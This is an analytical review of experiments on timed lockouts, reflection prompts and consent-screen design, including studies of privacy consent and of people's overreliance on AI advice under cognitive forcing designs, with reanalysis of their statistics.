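Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, compared a delay with other ways of making people reflect. They gave 1,748 British residents four trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. (The answer is second, but many people say first.) They told one group to think for at least 20 seconds before answering each question. This group's scores were almost the same as those of people given no instructions, with a difference of 0.05 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. People who had to explain each answer in writing did considerably better (0.47), and so did people who first had a short training in three common biases (0.52).

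The delay in this experiment was voluntary, and people followed it on only 67% of the questions. The delayed group averaged 91 seconds on the four questions, only 16 seconds more than people left to themselves. The trained group averaged 82 seconds and still scored higher than the delayed group.

Isler and Yilmaz (2022) tested an enforced wait in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*. They assigned 3,667 people to 18 conditions of about 200 each and gave them five problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and people had to work out the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 pence, but the correct answer is 5 pence. In two conditions, people could not submit an answer for 10 or 20 seconds, while the screen showed a running timer and the words "Carefully consider your answer".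 These conditions were in effect timed lockouts with a reflection prompt. The table compares them with the other reflection techniques that worked.

| Condition | Median time on the five problems | Size of effect on score (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| No technique (two control groups) | 93 and 87 seconds | – |
| 10-second lockout | 100 seconds | 0.01 |
| 20-second lockout | 139 seconds | 0.02 |
| 20 pence for each correct answer | 105 seconds | 0.18 |
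| Written explanation of each answer | 389 seconds | 0.19 |
| Short training in biases | 113 seconds | 0.31 |
| Long training in biases | 127 seconds | 0.58 |

The 10-second lockout was a weak test, because most people would have taken longer than that anyway. The 20-second lockout added about ten seconds to each problem, and scores still didn't improve. With groups of this size, the margin of error on each effect is roughly 0.17 either way, so the longer lockout might have helped about as much as the payment did, but probably not as much as either form of training. But the training taught people to spot traps much like those in the test, so it may not help them with other decisions.

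Hurrying people did lower their scores, by 0.38 when they were told to answer within ten seconds and by 0.46 when they were told to answer within five. Many earlier experiments had compared hurried people with delayed people and had no group that could choose its own pace. The delayed group looks better in such an experiment, and it is easy to mistake the harm from hurrying for a benefit of the delay.

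People often hurry through consent screens, though, so a fairer test of a lockout would start with people who had answered in haste. One of the 18 conditions came close to this. The researchers told participants to answer within five seconds, then showed them their answer and had them reconsider it for at least ten seconds. The average score rose from about 1.6 out of five to 2.1, close to the 2.2 of people who had worked at their own pace. This is the best evidence in either experiment for a pause after a choice. But no group got a second look without the wait, so the chance to revise may explain the whole gain.

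Isler and Yilmaz also asked people how much they had relied on reason. Participants told to use reason instead of emotion reported doing so far more than the control groups did (0.93), but they scored no better. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether a pause made them think.

### Default options and diagnoses

Research on default options is closer to consent, because it concerns choices where no answer is right for everyone. *Nudgeability* (de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021) reviews what makes people more or less susceptible to nudges, which are design choices that steer people without removing any of their options. It concludes that more time to choose does not by itself weaken the effect of a default. In one study, people who were told to deliberate before choosing amenities for a new apartment were still swayed when the sustainable ones were the default.

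Other exercises seem to work better. Defaults may lose some of their influence when people state their preferences before choosing, and can lose their effect entirely when people list good points of the alternative. De Ridder and colleagues caution that few studies have tried to stimulate deliberation. Still, their findings resemble those on reasoning problems, where people benefited from a specific task and not from extra time alone. On a consent screen, this would mean asking patients what they want from research before showing them the request, rather than making them wait after they have answered.

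Medical research on cognitive forcing offers only limited evidence on this question. In the two trials described earlier, training helped mental health professionals but not medical students. One possible reason is that a professional may already know the right diagnosis and need only a reminder to consider it, whereas a student who has never learned about a disease won't identify it by thinking for another minute. Likewise, a patient who hasn't read the terms of a data-sharing agreement won't learn them by pausing to think. However, neither trial tested an enforced wait by itself.

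### Weighing the cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who accept an answer without checking it are making a strategic choice rather than following an unavoidable reflex. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, often without being aware of it, and accept the answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

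In five studies, 731 people worked on mazes with a simulated AI system. Each maze had four possible exits, and the system suggested one, which was wrong about a fifth of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, the path the system had supposedly taken. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

In the first study, highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones (50 squares by 50), which were laborious to solve alone. In the second study, some people received the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace. These people accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the path highlighted, and about as many as those who had no explanation. In the third study, 15 people saw the path turn blue where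 it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong suggestion.

Vasconcelos and colleagues examined rewards in their last two studies. In the first of these, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the second, the researchers measured how much people would pay to make checking easier, by offering 100 credits for working without an explanation and a smaller, varying amount for working with one. People gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one.

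The five studies give good reason to think that people check more when checking is easy and the answer matters to them. The evidence that making checking easier works better than imposing a delay is weaker, because none of the studies included a delay. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing functions work by making it harder to rely on the AI system, but they offer this as a conjecture about other researchers' results. The mazes also suited explanations unusually well, since a line through a wall is plainly wrong. Their paper leaves open whether the theory extends to decisions without a correct answer, which include most consent decisions.

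### Predictions for a consent screen

The two accounts make different predictions about a consent screen, and a little algebra shows where they part. The symbols here are an extension of the cost-benefit account, which Vasconcelos and colleagues state in words. Suppose a patient is about to agree by habit. Let *p* be the chance that this is the wrong choice for them, *q* the chance that checking would reveal it, and *L* how much they would mind. Checking takes *t* seconds, each worth *w* to the patient, and a mental effort of *e*. A lockout of *d* seconds makes the first *d* seconds of checking free, since the patient has to wait anyway. Checking is then worthwhile if

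*pqL* > *e* + *w* × max(*t* − *d*, 0).

The cost-benefit account predicts that a ten-second lockout will barely help if it shows only a countdown. If the terms are on an earlier page and take five minutes to read, as the policy for the children's app would, reading them takes 290 seconds longer than waiting out the lockout. If the patient tries to decide from memory instead, *t* is small but so is *q*, because someone who never read the terms is unlikely to remember anything useful.

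If a 40-word summary appears beside the countdown, the patient can read it in about ten seconds, so reading takes no extra time. *q* also rises, as long as the summary mentions what the patient would object to, such as the inclusion of psychiatric notes. The account therefore predicts a clear improvement. It also predicts some improvement from the summary alone, because ten seconds of reading is little effort for anyone who cares about the answer. The countdown can't increase *L*, however, so a patient who doesn't mind who sees the records still has no reason to read even 40 words.

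Designers who rely on the default-interventionist model would expect a countdown alone to help at least those patients who already know something relevant, because it delays the habitual click long enough for analytical processing to begin. They would expect less from a summary alone, since a patient acting by habit may press Agree before reading it. They too would expect the two to work well together, so an experiment that compares only the combination with an ordinary form can't show which account is right. The experiment also needs a group with only the countdown and a group with only the summary.

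Experiments on reasoning support the cost-benefit account's prediction for a countdown used alone, though the participants could see the whole problem and were not trying to get to another screen. In the two-response studies, most people kept their first answer even when they had unlimited time to change it, which is another reason to expect modest results from any of these designs.

### When a successful pause tells researchers something

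Jessica Hullman, who studies how people make decisions with data, raised a related problem on a statistics blog in 2022. She was disappointed that researchers working on misinformation, AI advice and computer security kept proposing much the same remedy, which was to make people stop and think. If an interruption is enough to fix people's decisions, she reasoned, then researchers were probably wrong to assume that people were already deciding deliberately. She considered her reaction partly unfair, because the problems are important and a simple interruption may well do more than the alternatives.

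In a follow-up comment, Hullman suggested that researchers could better use such findings as a baseline for judging more elaborate remedies, since the effect of a forcing function estimates how much paying attention accounts for by itself. For example, if a summary with a countdown beats an ordinary consent form, the improvement may come entirely from the interruption rather than the wording of the summary. Researchers could find out by including a group that sees only the countdown.

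A countdown that doesn't change people's choices is harder to interpret. People may have spent the wait on something else, or they may have thought about their choice and seen no reason to change it. Records of task switching can only partly distinguish these cases. Hullman expected the harder problems to involve people who do reason deliberately, but from beliefs that guide them almost automatically. A parent might think for a minute and conclude that every app takes the data anyway. That parent needs evidence that refusing would make a difference, which a longer countdown doesn't provide.

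## Tests of timed pauses on consent screens

None of the experiments on consent screens separates the effect of a countdown from that of a summary, and most change several things at once. Their results are still fairly consistent in one respect, which is that having to wait mostly doesn't change what people choose, except perhaps where the screen had been steering them towards a choice.

### A pause against a default that favours sharing

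The most favourable result comes from Leimstädtner, Sörries and Müller-Birn (2023), in *Investigating Responsible Nudge Design for Informed Decision-Making Enabling Transparent and Reflective Decision-Making*. They tested a consent interface on crowdworkers signing up for an online survey platform. Signing up was a secondary task, as consent usually is, and the default option favoured sharing data. The researchers tried two remedies, a reflection prompt with a timed lockout and a notice revealing that the form was nudging people.

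The prompt significantly narrowed the gap between participants' privacy attitudes and what they shared. Telling participants about the nudge did not significantly weaken its influence.

A pause may have an effect when a default option is already selected, because a person can press Accept without having decided anything and may first look at the options during the lockout. This differs from asking people to reconsider a choice they have just made. But the prompt and the lockout appeared together, so either may have caused the effect. A designer who wants to undo the effect of a default could also remove the default.

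In *Don’t accept all and continue*, Gerber, Stöver and colleagues (2023) tested a timer, colour highlighting and a social cue on cookie notices, and found no significant differences in which buttons people clicked. Defaults that left tracking off unless people opted in did significantly reduce acceptance. With 167 participants spread over several designs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the timer. It also measured acceptance, which may fall without people making better decisions.

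### The same pause without a default

In their later study of medical data, Leimstädtner and colleagues removed the default. They recruited 227 people on Mechanical Turk in January 2023 and asked them to imagine they had an account with HealthBridge, a fictional service for storing health records. On behalf of university researchers, HealthBridge asked for participants' email addresses so that the researchers could tell them about projects, for anonymised data from devices such as smartwatches, and for diagnoses and treatment records without names. Participants had to answer all three requests using Yes/No buttons with neither answer selected in advance.

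When participants pressed Accept, the button turned grey for ten seconds and they saw a request to take more time to think about their selection. They could change their answers during the countdown. The researchers cite Gould and colleagues' number-copying experiments as their reason for keeping the lockout short, although ten seconds was the longest lockout in those experiments and had the most task switching.

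Participants were in one of three groups:

- **Plain prompt (84 people).** They chose, saw the prompt, and filled in a questionnaire about privacy afterwards.
- **Questionnaire first (63 people).** They filled in the questionnaire, then chose and saw the same prompt.
- **Values shown (80 people).** They filled in the questionnaire and chose, and the prompt then told them how well their choices matched their answers. Beside it was a picture of two waves that drifted out of step as the mismatch grew.

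All three groups had the lockout, so none could serve as a control for it. But the software recorded what people had selected when they first pressed Accept, which is presumably what an ordinary form would have submitted. Comparing the first and final selections therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how the whole interruption affected people's choices. The comparison can't separate the effect of the countdown from that of the message, or either from the effect of simply having a chance to revise.

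#### The value discrepancy score

To measure value congruence, the researchers calculated a value discrepancy score. They put a person's privacy concern and their choices on the same scale and took the difference. Zero means that the two match perfectly, and higher scores mean a worse match. The paper doesn't spell out how it counts the choices, but zero can only mean a match if refusing a request counts as protecting privacy. On that reading, for someone whose answers to the questionnaire average *c* on its seven-point scale and who refuses *r* of the three requests, the score is

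|(*c* − 1)/6 − *r*/3|.

(The paper gives the range of the choice score as 0 to 4, which is hard to square with three requests.)

A participant whose answers average 5.8, close to the average in the experiment, has a concern of 4.8/6, or 0.8. If she agrees to all three requests, her score is also 0.8. If she decides during the countdown to keep her diagnoses private, she has refused a third of the requests, and her score falls to 0.47. Withholding the smartwatch data as well lowers it to 0.13, but refusing the email request too raises it slightly, to 0.2.

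This participant may have had good reason to agree to everything. The questionnaire covers privacy on the internet in general, and someone can distrust online companies but willingly give anonymised data to university researchers. Her generosity would still be scored as a mistake. Leimstädtner and colleagues acknowledge that values other than privacy may have influenced people's choices. They also suspect that the questionnaire overstates concern, because people tend to agree with statements that contain words such as "privacy" and "autonomy". A lower score is therefore only weak evidence of a better decision.

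#### How few people changed their choices

| Group | Average score before the pause | Average score after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.614 | 0.629 |
| Questionnaire first | 0.548 | 0.565 |
| Values shown | 0.555 | 0.539 |

None of these changes was statistically significant, and the average moved slightly in the wrong direction in the two groups with the plain prompt. The scores were so high that most participants must have agreed to most of HealthBridge's requests, whatever they said about privacy.

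The published test results also imply that 14 of the 227 people, or about 6%, had a different score after the pause. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which excludes everyone whose score stayed the same and ranks the others by how much they changed. The reported statistics and *p*-values fit only if the score changed for five people in the first group, five in the second and four in the third. This count would miss anyone who swapped one item for another, but such swaps were probably rare.

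Leimstädtner and colleagues suggest that presenting the options equally may have been enough to make people decide deliberately, leaving the prompt little to correct. That is possible, but the results would look the same if people had just watched the countdown and pressed the button again. Participants' scores on a test of what they remembered don't suggest close attention. The test had eight questions, such as whether the form had offered to let commercial providers buy the data (it hadn't). Participants gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, and the group averages ranged from 1.9 to 2.8. Someone who answered five correctly and three incorrectly would have scored 2.

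#### Did seeing their own values help?

In the study's main positive finding, people who saw how well their choices matched their values ended with a lower discrepancy than those who saw the plain prompt (0.54 against 0.62, *p* = 0.018). The researchers conclude that this kind of prompt can improve value congruence, but their own figures make that doubtful because most of the difference existed before the prompt appeared.

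The two groups already differed by 0.059 when participants first pressed Accept, and they differed by 0.090 after the pause. So about two-thirds of the final gap came from choices people made before seeing any prompt. The only difference in treatment by then was that one group had filled in the questionnaire, so either the questionnaire or chance produced that part of the gap. The prompt can account for at most the remaining third, which depends on the nine people in the two groups whose scores changed.

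The results from the group that had the questionnaire first and then the plain prompt suggest the same thing. Its final average was 0.56, not significantly different from that of the group that saw its values (*p* = 0.281). The questionnaire's effect on people's first selections narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.059). Asking people what they care about before they choose may well do more than reminding them afterwards, which would fit the research on defaults that de Ridder and colleagues reviewed, but this experiment can't settle the question.

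The researchers ran six tests of their three main hypotheses and did not correct their *p*-values for the number of tests. They argue that corrections make real effects easier to miss, and they published all their results and data so that readers could judge for themselves. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.008 for six tests. The main finding would fail at that threshold but would pass if the correction counted only the two tests of its own hypothesis.

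In a further analysis, people with above-average privacy concern had a discrepancy of 0.525 when they saw their values and 0.66 when they saw the plain prompt (*p* = 0.003). People with below-average concern showed no significant difference. This analysis also compares final choices instead of changes, so the questionnaire could again explain the difference.

Leimstädtner and colleagues report excluding 414 of 621 complete submissions for failing attention checks, which would leave 207 people, not 227. They blame automated form-filling and text generation for much of the poor data and question whether Mechanical Turk is still worth using.

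### What patients thought of the prompt

Before taking the design to a hospital, the researchers showed a paper version to seven experts, two of them medical practitioners. The experts objected to scoring people's values because it would mean processing more personal data than the decision required. Some also worried that patients would take "values" to mean blood values. The researchers dropped the score and instead had patients first write down what mattered to them when sharing data, what worried them about it, and what good it might do. After patients decided, the interface showed them these answers during the lockout.

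In the winter of 2023–24, twelve inpatients at the psychosomatic unit of a German university hospital tried a consent interface that prompted them to review their choices. They thought aloud while making a hypothetical decision about donating their records to research, which took 18 minutes on average, and then gave interviews. Six welcomed the chance to reflect and review. One said the prompt had made them read the options again and briefly consider changing their decision. Another found the review unnecessary, and a third participant thought the prompt was one more attempt to collect data.

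Patients who volunteer to test a design in front of its makers may be inclined to like it, and none of these patients tried a version without the pause. Their remarks about how they decided are more informative. The researchers' analysis lists eight of the twelve as having decided immediately. One of the eight was happy to sign at once and saw no point in spending 15 minutes on the privacy terms. Another patient mainly wanted to help other people but was put off by uncertainty over whether health insurers would be involved. That patient needed an answer that more time in front of the screen wouldn't have provided, and one participant asked for a telephone hotline.

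### Timed pages and a quiz

Ma and colleagues used timers to delay the next page of a privacy policy rather than the confirm button, so parents waited with the terms in front of them, before being asked to decide. If pauses work by giving people time to read, they should work best here. The researchers were testing a legal proposal to make companies show that people understood what they agreed to.

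They randomly assigned 293 parents of children aged three to eight to one of six versions of the learning app's policy. One was the plain version described at the start. Four others highlighted the passages that answered the quiz questions, and two of these also had short explanations in simpler language alongside. Two of the four highlighted versions, one with explanations and one without, were timed. They split the policy into six pages and held parents on each page for at least five seconds. In the sixth version, parents read the plain policy and then slides recapping the key terms, spending at least five seconds on each slide.

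| Version | Passed the quiz first time | Median time on the policy | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | 10 seconds | 17.4% |
| Highlighted | 19.1% | 8 seconds | 19.1% |
| Highlighted, timed pages | 30.6% | 55 seconds | 24.5% |
| Highlighted and explained | 20.8% | 39 seconds | 40.8% |
| Highlighted and explained, timed pages | 14.5% | 51 seconds | 43.6% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 41.7% | 70 seconds | 31.2% |

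More than twice as many parents passed with the slides as with plain text, but it is hard to credit the timer. The slides also presented the key terms a second time, as questions and answers, and some of these were close to the quiz questions. For example, one slide paired a question about what personal identifiers the app collects with an answer listing the IP address and the type of web browser. In the quiz, parents were asked for an example of a persistent identifier, and the right answer was "Web browser type or IP address".

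The statistical support is also weaker than the gap suggests. Pass rates differed across the six versions overall (*p* = 0.015), but average quiz scores did not (*p* = 0.12). After correcting for the 15 possible comparisons between pairs of versions, the researchers singled out only one difference as reliable, between the best version (the slides) and the worst (the timed pages with explanations). The difference between the slides and plain text has an uncorrected *p*-value of about 0.01, which is too high to be significant after the correction.

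#### The effect of the timed pages

Two comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the delay, because the versions compared had the same text and differed only in the timer and the division into pages. Adding timed pages to the highlighted policy raised the pass rate from 19.1% to 30.6%, but adding them to the highlighted and explained policy lowered it from 20.8% to 14.5%.

Both effects could be due to chance. Calculated from the published counts, the first is a rise of 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6 to +29) and the second is a fall of 6 points (−21 to +8). Their average is a rise of about 3 points (−9 to +14). The timed pages might have helped moderately or done slight harm, and a larger experiment would be needed to tell.

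A quarter of the parents who had the explanations without a timer spent five seconds or less on the policy. The timer prevented this by making parents spend at least 30 seconds on the six pages, but the pass rate was no higher.

Parents given the timed, highlighted pages slowed down, but they still typically spent only 55 seconds on about 1,200 words. That is 22 words a second, more than five times an ordinary reading pace. They may have read only the highlighted passages, which would have been a sensible use of the time. Parents understood some terms poorly in every version. Only 32.4% knew on their first attempt that an outside party would settle disputes with a binding decision, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four answers.

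#### A second attempt

In three of the groups (the two with explanations and the one with slides), parents who failed the quiz could not consent. They learned which answers were wrong, but not the right ones, then reviewed the policy again and retook the quiz. The timed pages look more useful on this second attempt. Of the parents who had explanations on timed pages, 34.0% passed on the second attempt, compared with 18.4% of those who had the same explanations without a timer. The timed group spent a median of 80 seconds on the second review, and the untimed group spent 8.5 seconds.

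The cost-benefit account described earlier may explain this difference. These parents now knew what they had missed and could not continue without it, so looking it up was worth the effort, and the timer kept them on the page long enough to do so. But with 47 and 38 people retaking the quiz, the difference could also be due to chance (*p* is about 0.1). Some of the improvement in every group probably came from eliminating wrong answers. A parent who ruled out their first answer and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time, and parents corrected 45% to 52% of their wrong answers.

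Even with two attempts, 31 of the 55 parents who had explanations on timed pages never passed the quiz. The retake added a median of 143 seconds to a process that had already taken 138. Parents in the groups with retakes were more likely to call the process a burden, whereas adding timed pages changed this only slightly. Most of the irritation therefore seems to have come from the second quiz or from being refused.

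#### What parents decided

The better quiz results matter less because they hardly changed what parents agreed to. In the three groups that could consent whatever their score, nearly everyone did, including 97.3% of those who failed the quiz, so the timed pages had almost no room to change the consent rate. Parents in the timed group took an extra 47 seconds, but hardly any of them declined.

Refusals were more common in the groups with explanations. Among parents in these groups who passed the quiz, about 29% refused when the pages had no timer and 21% when they did. These rates are approximate because the paper's consent percentages imply that more parents passed than its quiz results show. Plain-language explanations may have alerted some parents to terms they disliked. Retaking the quiz may also have put some off, although every parent who passed after seeing the slides consented, including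 the few who needed a second attempt.

### Waiting to post and paying in two steps

People arguing for friction often cite two other experiments, though neither locked a confirm button. In one, *Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, Wang, Leon and colleagues tried to help Facebook users avoid posts they would regret. A 1Cademy summary of the same title (2021) describes three designs. The first showed the profile pictures of people who could see the post. The second gave users ten seconds to edit or cancel a post before it went out, and the third added a warning to this countdown when the post might seem negative.

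According to the 1Cademy notes, people with the plain countdown generally posted less often, and most liked having extra time to fix typos or soften what they had written. The warning annoyed some users so much that they wrote more negative posts in protest. In a later six-week trial with 28 Facebook users, reminders of who could see a post prevented some unintended disclosures without bothering people much, but reactions to the delay were mixed.

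The countdown on Facebook was a grace period, after which the post appeared automatically unless the user had stopped it. Users could also see their own words, and a typo or a cruel remark is fairly easy to spot. This made the task closer to checking a copied number than to considering who might use one's medical records.

The other experiment, by Amit Zac and colleagues (2025), used a mock trading platform called BeanStocks. According to Lau's *When Friction Is a Design Feature, Not a Flaw*, more than 2,500 British adults saw a special offer pop up while they believed they were evaluating the site's design. Some saw a neutral offer, while others saw one with a manipulative design, such as a far more prominent Accept button, wording that made people feel guilty for declining, or a layout that made declining hard. The prominent button raised acceptance by more than 20 percentage points, and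 the other two designs raised it by less.

People who accepted then reached a payment page, where they had to choose an amount to invest or cancel. The effect of the manipulative designs dropped sharply there. Lau takes this as evidence that people resist manipulation better when they have a moment to think, but nobody had to wait. The payment page required a new decision, mentioned money and let people cancel, including those who had clicked in the manipulative pop-up only because the button was prominent. The experiment is good evidence for adding a second step with a specific question, but provides little evidence about timers.

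It does fit with the first experiment by Leimstädtner and colleagues. In both, the interface had steered people towards an answer, and an interruption partly reversed that influence. When Leimstädtner and colleagues removed the steering, there was no comparable influence for their prompt to reverse.

### Friction in consent to research

Medical researchers who recruit through phone apps have built friction into consent without using timers. John Wilbanks, who worked on such apps at the non-profit research organisation Sage Bionetworks, argues in *Design Issues in E-Consent* (2018) that informed consent needs intentional friction because using phones has trained people to accept terms without reading them. Each of Sage's screens presented one idea, with an icon, a headline and an optional page of detail. The designers illustrated the risk of a privacy breach with a red hand raised to signal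 "stop" because the usual padlock would have suggested that the data were safe.

A short quiz followed. In the first studies, people had to answer every question correctly before they could sign. In later, lower-risk studies, a wrong answer led to more explanation, and people could enrol whatever their final score. More than 100,000 people had enrolled in studies supported by Sage since March 2015, so this amount of friction didn't prevent recruitment. Wilbanks reports that an early evaluation found a wide range of understanding among participants, but gives no comparison with a simpler form, so it is less clear whether the friction led to better decisions. The experience of Ma and colleagues suggests that nearly everyone who fails a quiz will still enrol if allowed to.

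Researchers could measure reading more directly than with a quiz. Douglas, McGorray and Ewell (2021), in *Some researchers wear yellow pants, but even fewer participants read consent forms*, planted a phrase in the consent forms for three in-person experiments to check whether participants had read them. The same method would work on a screen with a timed lockout. If people who had to wait were no more likely to remember the phrase, researchers would know that the wait had not led to more reading. They couldn't learn this just from seeing that people's choices stayed the same.

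Everyone Sage consulted said the best part of traditional consent was the conversation with a member of the research team. An app that has to enrol thousands of people removes that conversation, and Wilbanks admits that his team had found no way to recreate the chance to ask questions or express doubt. A countdown doesn't recreate that chance either. The patient who worried about health insurers could have asked a nurse about this in less time than the screens took.

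Wilbanks also doubts that investigators will choose a demanding consent process if it reduces enrolment. He imagines an investigator choosing between one that enrols half of those who start it and a single click that enrols more. He expects the investigator to choose the click, because more participants mean more data, and perhaps a better paper and further grants.

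## The 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing and AI advice

Tests on consent screens provide little support for pauses, so the case for them relies on research on AI advice. That research draws heavily on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which brought cognitive forcing functions from medicine into AI-assisted decisions.

Designers had hoped that people would catch an AI system's mistakes if the system explained its recommendations. In earlier studies, however, people still accepted wrong recommendations, even when they would have decided better alone. Buçinca and her colleagues suspected that people seldom read each explanation closely, because that takes effort, and instead form a general impression of whether the system is any good. The mere presence of an explanation may even improve that impression. If so, clearer explanations won't help much until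 something gets people to read them.

### Finding the carbohydrates

Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to make it lower in carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. They picked one of about ten ingredients to remove, then one of about ten replacements. Every meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the others. The researchers scored whether participants found that ingredient, and whether they also picked the best replacement for it. Someone guessing at random would find the ingredient about 10% of the time and get both right about 1% of the time.

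The researchers used a formula to determine the best replacement for an ingredient. They measured the similarity of two ingredients as the number of flavour molecules they share divided by the number found in either, or |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, where *A* and *B* are the two sets of molecules. They then took the ten ingredients most similar to the one being replaced and ranked them by the harmonic mean of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction, which is high only when both are high. Hardly anyone could work out this ranking by looking at a plate, so finding the ingredient to replace is a fairer test of judgement than choosing its replacement.

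The AI system was simulated, which let the researchers decide when it would be wrong. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrate, with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing the next highest, which was already low in carbohydrate. For instance, given a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. Anyone who compared its list with the picture could see that the rice was missing.

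The researchers recruited 260 American adults on Mechanical Turk and paid them $2.50 for about 15 minutes, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each of three batches. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different version of the interface for each block. The first question in a block was for practice, and the AI system was wrong on three of the other 12. The researchers excluded 49 people who had chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55% of their answers. They also excluded 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not report, leaving 199 participants. The 49 were probably clicking without looking, so the results omit the kind of person a consent lockout is mostly meant for.

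### Three ways of holding back the advice

In one condition, participants had no AI system. In two others, they saw its recommendation and explanation immediately, and one of these added a note about the system's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs offered the same recommendation and explanation, but later:

- **On demand.** Participants had to press a button to see the advice.
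- **Update.** Participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** Participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the advice appeared.

Only the update design made people commit to anything. In the on-demand design, people could press the button at once, and the researchers considered it a light form of forcing. The wait design only required people to wait 30 seconds. The researchers expected them to form a guess during that time and then check whether the explanation supported it.

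The idea of a wait in the 2021 experiment came from *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), which suggested that a system advising on something as important as parole should perhaps respond more slowly. Park's master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), describes online and in-person studies in which people made simple visual judgements with advice from a faster or a slower algorithm. When the algorithm was slower, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. In interviews, in-person participants often said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. Forcing functions are meant to prompt this kind of thinking, but the only evidence that it happened is what participants reported.

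Participants might also follow a slow system less because they think it is a poor one, which Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, offer as a possible explanation for any effect of the wait. But slowness doesn't always count against a system. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on a French website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, and found that answers slowed by congestion at the companies running the models had no detectable advantage or disadvantage in the voting.

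Later writers have sometimes described the three designs wrongly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) says participants had to consider explicitly why the AI suggestion might be wrong. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, mentions a checklist, or a timer that keeps people from responding too quickly. None of the three designs worked in these ways. The error about the timer matters most for consent, because it makes the experiment sound like a test of a locked confirm button, when in fact the timer delayed the AI's recommendation.

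### When the advice was wrong

The table gives the share of questions in each category. The paper's tables combine the two conditions with immediate explanations into one group and the three forcing designs into another.

| | No AI | Immediate explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, all questions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Found the ingredient, AI wrong | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
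| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Chose some other wrong ingredient, AI wrong | – | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Full answer right, all questions | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Full answer right, AI wrong | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

On the questions that the AI system got wrong, people working alone found the ingredient about half the time, but people who saw the system's recommendation and explanation immediately found it only 8% of the time. People who used the forcing designs found it 27% of the time, recovering a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Overreliance fell from 64% to 48% with these designs (*p* = 0.003).

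Other mistakes did not become more common as overreliance fell, so nearly all the decisions that no longer followed the AI system were correct. This suggests that people had looked at the plate. If forcing had only made them distrust the system and rely on their unaided judgement, about half of those decisions should have been wrong in some other way, adding about eight percentage points to the other mistakes. The experiment was too small to rule out this possibility.

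The drop in overreliance also applies only to the choice of ingredient. The share of full answers that followed the AI system when it was wrong fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change, but correct full answers rose significantly.

Buçinca and colleagues detected no differences among the three forcing designs, but they had little chance of detecting any. They analysed 663 decisions on questions with wrong advice. At three per block, that makes 221 blocks across the five conditions with an AI system, or about 44 people per condition. Judging from the published standard errors, the margin of error on a difference between two of the forcing designs is around plus or minus 14 percentage points, while the whole improvement in finding the ingredient was 19 points. Making people wait could therefore work about as well as making them answer first, or much worse. In the on-demand design,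 participants who never pressed the button couldn't follow the wrong advice, so less overreliance there doesn't necessarily mean that anyone evaluated the advice more carefully.

### How often the AI has to be wrong

The researchers had also predicted that forcing would improve decisions overall, but it didn't. Participants found the ingredient in 57% of all questions with forcing and 56% with immediate explanations, and they got the full answer in 33% and 35%, but neither difference was significant. Since forcing helped when the advice was wrong, it must have made decisions somewhat worse when the advice was right.

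The size of that harm can be worked out from the averages. Let *C* be the chance of finding the ingredient when the advice is correct. Three-quarters of the questions had correct advice, so for immediate explanations

0.75*C* + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.56, which gives *C* = 0.72,

and for the forcing designs

0.75*C* + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.57, which gives *C* = 0.67.

Forcing therefore cost about 5 percentage points when the advice was right and gained 19 when it was wrong. If the AI system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, forcing comes out ahead when

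0.19*p* > 0.05(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.05/0.24 ≈ 0.21.

So cognitive forcing helps overall only if the system is wrong more than about one time in five. The simulated system was wrong one time in four, just above that threshold, so the gain and the loss almost cancelled out.

The published averages have only two decimal places, and the threshold is sensitive to the rounding. Write *G* for the gain when the advice is wrong and *D* for the difference over all questions. The threshold is then

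(0.25*G* − *D*) / (*G* − *D*).

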